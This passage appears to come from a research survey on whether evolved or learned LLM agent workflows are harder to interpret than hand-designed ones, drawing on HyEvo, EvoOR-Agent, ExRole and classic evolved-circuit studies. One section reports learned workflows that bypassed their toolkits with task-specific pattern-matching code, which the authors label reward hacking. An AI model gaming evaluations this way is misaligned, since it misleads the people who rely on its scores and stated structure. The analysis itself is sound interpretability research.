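Starting from building blocks that people have already named can narrow the search. *EvoFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses blocks such as step-by-step reasoning, self-reflection and debate. A language model combines existing workflows into a new one, and the method can also rewrite a prompt or replace the model behind an agent. Selection favours workflows that balance score and cost well, while preserving variety. Because people supplied the blocks, they can usually recognise the parts of the resulting workflow.

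HyEvo has no such library. It starts from a single call to a language model and lets a meta agent write new parts, which can be model calls with their own prompts or pieces of ordinary code. One round goes as follows:

- Propose: the meta agent reads a parent workflow, the log of its failures and two other workflows. It writes a diagnosis and then a new workflow.
- Score: the software runs the new workflow on half of the validation problems, and on the other half only if it does well enough. Accuracy makes up 90% of the score, and low cost and high speed make up 5% each.
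- Keep: an archive holds the best workflow for each combination of size and share of model calls.
- Vary: the software picks another parent, usually from the archive or from past workflows, and the next round begins. Two separate populations exchange their best workflows every 15 rounds.

Xu and colleagues traced the ancestry of the best workflow for MATH, a set of competition problems. One population of workflows had added code that checks the format of the answer, while another had split the work into analysing a problem and solving it. After an exchange between the populations, the meta agent combined the two ideas into a workflow that analyses the problem, solves it and checks the format, calling the model again only if the check fails. Nobody assigned these jobs, but they are easy to understand. With GPT-4o mini, HyEvo scored 53.9% on MATH, compared with 51.7% for an earlier search method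 called AFlow, at half the cost.

### What a selection history can explain

The diagnosis by HyEvo's meta agent explains only why the agent proposed a change. The software kept the change because of the score, which may have risen for a different reason. HyEvo's parts may still seem to have both a purpose and a history, because the diagnosis resembles a stated purpose.

HyEvo also scores whole workflows, so a useless part can survive by belonging to a good one. The penalty for slowness does little to prevent this. By HyEvo's formula, a part that adds 10 seconds to a 30-second workflow lowers the score by 0.0033. The reported accuracies are consistent with a validation set of 119 problems, where one more correct answer raises the score by 0.0076. A single lucky answer can therefore outweigh the penalty for a useless part. Because the archive keeps the best workflow of each size, a large workflow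 can also become a parent without beating the smaller ones.

Some searches leave a more informative history. Kumar and colleagues built several learners, one of which edits a single workflow. It accepts an edit if accuracy rises on the training tasks, or if accuracy stays the same on those tasks and rises on a second set. Each accepted edit therefore has before-and-after scores, much like an ablation in reverse. The comparison is imperfect because one edit can change several things, and an edit with no effect can be accepted by luck.

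Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolving Agent Architectures and Interpretable Reasoning for Automated Optimization*, give every step of a workflow its own score. Their system, EvoOR-Agent, turns descriptions of problems such as scheduling into mathematical models and writes code to solve them. It represents workflows as paths through a graph whose edges are steps. After each generation, the weight w of a step moves halfway towards the average accuracy of the workflows that used it:

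w ← w + 0.5 × (average accuracy − w)

This weight reflects how well the workflows containing a step perform, not the step's effect on them, a distinction Pearl describes as seeing versus doing. A step that only starts a log file gets a high weight if all the good workflows include it. The software deletes steps whose weight stays below 0.1 for several generations. But the underlying model scores 62.9% with no workflow, so a step that contributes nothing will probably stay above that threshold. The rule should mainly remove steps whose workflows almost always fail.

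A search restricted to teams also can't show that a team was necessary. Dylan and colleagues tested this by evolving both a team and a single agent. According to Yang and colleagues, the evolved team of Planner, Executor and Critic did no better than the evolved single agent when both used the same total number of model calls. An evolved Critic may therefore have beaten other Critics even though the team didn't need a Critic at all.

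### An evolved path beside a hand-made one

EvoOR-Agent's best workflow after eight generations has 35 steps. To see what evolution had added, Huang and colleagues mapped the path of OR-LLM-Agent, a pipeline that people had designed for the same kind of problem, onto the evolved graph. That path mostly follows a coarse sequence of loading the problem, writing a model, writing code, running it and evaluating the result.

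The evolved path has more steps in between. It defines the sets, parameters, variables, objective and constraints one at a time instead of writing the whole model at once. Before writing code, it checks whether the problem is linear and whether an exact solution is feasible, then chooses a method. If the solver finds no solution, it goes back to look for a mistake in the model. Someone who knows the hand-made pipeline can read these steps as a more detailed version of it.

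The more detailed, evolved workflow was also more accurate. With the same DeepSeek model, its accuracy was 81.6% on industrial problems and 84.2% on textbook problems, compared with 69.0% and 76.8% for the hand-made pipeline. It also used about 29% more tokens per problem.

However, Huang and colleagues had fixed much of the structure by hand. Every path had to go through analysis, modelling and coding in that order, and the software could merge similar steps only within a phase, so it is no surprise that the evolved path lines up with a pipeline that has the same phases. The comparison shows that people can describe the added steps, but Huang and colleagues didn't remove them one at a time to test whether each one helps.

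### Workflows that bypass their tools

Kumar and colleagues designed their framework to keep agents modular. Every part has an interface with a name, input and output types, and a plain-language description. The part itself may be ordinary code or a "pseudo-tool", a language-model call that receives only the inputs passed to it. An interpreter can therefore examine a pseudo-tool without reading the earlier parts of the run.

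Kumar and colleagues had strong language models write workflows for eight tasks, using either human-made tools or tools learned from earlier runs. On three tasks (planning meetings, planning trips and applying basketball league rules), some of the learned workflows called no language model at all. These were Python programs, sometimes hundreds of steps long, that picked out patterns in the text and searched for a solution without using the toolkit. On trip planning, accuracy rose from 21% with the hand-made workflow to as much as 100%. They call this approach "reward hacking", although most of the programs also worked on new cases.

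Anyone who knows Python can read each line of such a program, and it gives the same output every time, so it isn't opaque in the way a neural network is. But explaining the system by the roles of its parts fails, because the tools in the toolkit have clear names and descriptions but play no actual role in this workflow. An interpreter who relied on the descriptions would misunderstand the system. Removing the tools and rerunning it would immediately show that they play no role.

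These three tasks also account for most of the learned workflows' advantage. The best learner averaged 0.76 over all eight tasks, compared with 0.55 for the hand-made workflows. On the other five tasks, the averages were 0.67 and 0.64. Even this small lead may be overstated, because the learner's score for each task is its best over several rounds, measured on data also used in choosing the edits.

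The learned tools get their readable names differently, from a language model that labelled the reasoning steps in earlier runs with phrases such as "verify suspect alibi". The model then merged labels that meant the same thing, kept the most frequent ones and wrote a description for each. Because the tools were selected by frequency rather than by their effect on the score, they are learned roles but not evolved ones in the sense used here. Their names describe what agents often did, which may not be what helped.

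### Moving a learned role to another agent

If training has produced a real role, the behaviour should stay the same when another agent takes the role or the agents speak in a different order. *ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three agents that answer questions requiring several linked facts. The agents take turns, and each turn ends with a search or an answer.

The roles came from 64 earlier runs. For each turn, the software summarised the agent's behaviour so far in 30 numbers, such as how often it had searched and how often it had found useful evidence. From these numbers, a small network learned to predict the agent's next action, whether it would find evidence later, and how well the run would end. The software then grouped the turns that this network represented similarly, and each group became a role with its own instructions. Finally, reinforcement learning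 trained the team while it used these roles.

People chose the four names in advance: Researcher, Coordinator, Verifier and Analyst. A scoring rule matched them to the groups and gave each group a different name where possible, so a group could get a name that fitted it poorly.

Liu and colleagues tested three speaking orders combined with three ways of assigning roles to agents, using 200 questions from the MuSiQue benchmark. The agents' behaviour changed with their role. The Researcher searched in 96.6% of its turns, the Analyst in 85.8% and the Verifier in 61.3%. Choices differed about 50 to 60 times as much between roles as between agents in the same role. Knowing the role also reduced the error in predicting an agent's next action by 19%, compared with knowing only which agent it was and how far the run had progressed.

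These results show that "Researcher" was not just another name for the first agent or the first speaker. But the test was fairly easy to pass, because all three agents share the same weights and the instructions move with the role, so little else distinguishes the agents. Hand-written roles might have passed too, but Liu and colleagues did not test them with the same swaps. A role that kept its behaviour on a different model would be stronger evidence.

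The names also fit less well than the behaviour suggests. The Verifier spent most of its turns searching, and the team did best in the order Verifier, Researcher, Analyst, even though a verifier in the ordinary sense has nothing to verify at the start of a run. Regrouping the same records with different random seeds also gave somewhat different roles, with agreement between 0.61 and 0.85, where 1 means identical groups.

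The learned roles' contribution is smaller than the main comparison implies. On MuSiQue, the team answered 31.5% of questions correctly, compared with 20.0% for a team without roles and 13.0% for one with hand-written roles. In a stricter test, Liu and colleagues trained four versions of the team, with and without learned roles and with and without rewards for individual turns:

| | Learned roles | No learned roles |
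|---|---|---|
| Rewards for individual turns | 30.0% | 26.5% |
| No such rewards | 29.5% | 29.0% |

Roles can be stable and distinctive without improving a team's results. On 200 questions, the roles added seven right answers in the first row and one in the second. On HotpotQA, where the agents had to search all of Wikipedia, the team with learned roles scored about 30%, compared with 33.5% for a team without roles and 34.5% for a team with random role prompts.

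### Teams assembled for one question

Who&When, the benchmark of failed runs described earlier, allows a comparison between Magentic-One, which people built by hand, and teams that the CaptainAgent algorithm assembled. For each question, CaptainAgent writes names and prompts for a new team and gives it tools. It can revise the team while working on the question, but no population of teams competes over many tasks, so the comparison doesn't test designed roles against evolved ones. The roles in these logs have no selection history to examine, and they can't owe their place to success, because Zhang and colleagues kept only the teams that failed.

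Whether failures are harder to diagnose in the hand-built system, Magentic-One, than in CaptainAgent depends on whether accuracy is compared with chance. A model that was given the right answer to each task and judged the logs step by step found the decisive step in 7.0% of Magentic-One's failures and 25.5% of CaptainAgent's. But Magentic-One's logs run to as many as 130 steps, while CaptainAgent's have at most 10, so a random guess is more than four times as likely to find the right step in CaptainAgent's. Relative to chance, the model did slightly better on Magentic-One.

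A model that read everything at once correctly named the responsible agent for 55.2% of Magentic-One's failures and 54.3% of CaptainAgent's. Random guessing would have been right 12.0% and 29.1% of the time, respectively, so the hand-built system, Magentic-One, again looks easier to diagnose after allowing for chance.

The length of the logs probably explains much of the gap in finding steps. In Magentic-One's logs, every method became less accurate as the logs got longer, with accuracy close to zero for the longest, which had 93 to 130 steps. On the TraceElephant benchmark, which also records what each agent had read, step accuracy was about 31% for both systems. But TraceElephant used different runs and a different method, so fuller records may not be the only reason the gap closed.

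Assembly does make it harder for an interpreter to learn what an agent usually does. A CaptainAgent specialist exists for a single question, so nobody can count its decisive errors over many runs, as Zhang and colleagues did for Magentic-One's WebSurfer.

### A designed chip, an evolved circuit and changing goals

The classic example of an opaque evolved system is a circuit described in Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). Thompson let an evolutionary search choose how to connect a block of 100 cells on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit had to tell a low tone from a high one without a clock to measure time, and it succeeded after thousands of generations.

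Thompson then held cells at a constant value, one after another, to find out which mattered. About a third did, including a few that had no connected path to the output. These unconnected cells apparently influenced the rest of the circuit through physical effects that a wiring diagram doesn't show. The circuit also worked less well on another part of the same chip. Thompson's search had scored only the behaviour of the physical chip and hadn't required the cells to interact only through their wires, so it could produce circuits that relied on other physical effects. The learned workflows that ignored their toolkits arose in a similar way, although anyone could read those programs.

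A designed system can also mislead an interpreter. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied methods from brain research to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. The chip's engineers had given its parts clear jobs, such as storing or adding numbers. Jonas and Kording disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether three video games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games.

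Removing any one of the remaining 385 transistors stopped some games but not others. Some were necessary for Donkey Kong alone, but each helps with a simple operation, such as adding, that any program can use, and the games differ in which operations they need. A careless interpreter might call these Donkey Kong transistors, and Jonas and Kording knew better only because engineers already understood the chip. Even in a well-designed system, experimenters who use ablation can assign the wrong function to a part if they remove parts at the wrong scale and test only a few behaviours. An interpreter who removed each agent from a team and tested the team on three tasks could make the same mistake.

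Evolution can also produce clear parts. In *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon evolved small logic circuits with four inputs. One goal was to output 1 if the first two inputs differed and the last two also differed. When this goal stayed fixed, the search usually found compact circuits with no clear division into parts. Kashtan and Alon then kept switching between this goal and one that required at least one pair to differ. Both goals require comparing the inputs within each pair, but they combine the results differently. The search now produced circuits with a separate module for each comparison and another to combine them. When the goal changed, these circuits could adapt by changing a few connections and keeping the modules.

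Both sets of circuits had evolved, so the difference in modularity came from the goals. This may explain why some learned workflows bypassed their tools. Each had to do well on one kind of task, where a program tailored to one input format was enough. A search that alternated between tasks with shared subtasks might favour reusable parts, though none of these workflow studies tested this.

### Origin, modularity, size and interfaces

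HyEvo's final workflow and EvoOR-Agent's path show that evolved systems are not always opaque. Evolved systems could still tend to be harder to interpret than designed ones. These comparisons can't establish whether they do, because the systems differ in more than whether they were evolved or designed.

Thompson's circuit and HyEvo's workflow both evolved, but they are made of very different material. HyEvo's meta agent writes prompts and code, which people can read, and the workflow's parts affect one another only through what they pass along. Thompson's search changed the settings of physical cells, which could interact in ways nobody had listed. Language models also learned from human text, so the parts they propose tend to resemble jobs that people already have names for. This makes evolved workflows easier to read, but also makes it easier to accept a part's name without checking that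 the part does what the name suggests.

Material can be readable without human design and without a loss in performance. Huang and colleagues compared two evolutionary searches that used the same model. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 75.8% when the search changed the text of workflows directly, and 84.1% when it worked on the graph of named steps. Using the graph did not make the search worse, at least on problems that suit its three phases.

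Whether a system's steps follow a fixed order can matter as much as who chose the order. Kumar and colleagues compared two kinds of system on 19 tasks, both using tools that people had made. One followed steps in an order fixed in code, while the other used an agent that chose each action as it went. The fixed workflows averaged 0.64, while the flexible agents averaged 0.56 and cost more than twice as much. Kumar and colleagues consider fixed workflows much easier to understand and predict. By that standard, a learned workflow with a fixed order may be easier to interpret than a hand-built agent that makes a new plan on every run.

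Size also makes a system harder to explain. The hand-built Magentic-One has only five agents, but none of the methods Zhang and colleagues tried could find the decisive step in its longest logs. EvoOR-Agent's path has 35 steps, far more than the hand-made pipeline, so it is more work to test, even though each step is simpler to describe. Testing every pair of its steps by ablation would take 595 comparisons, however readable the labels are.
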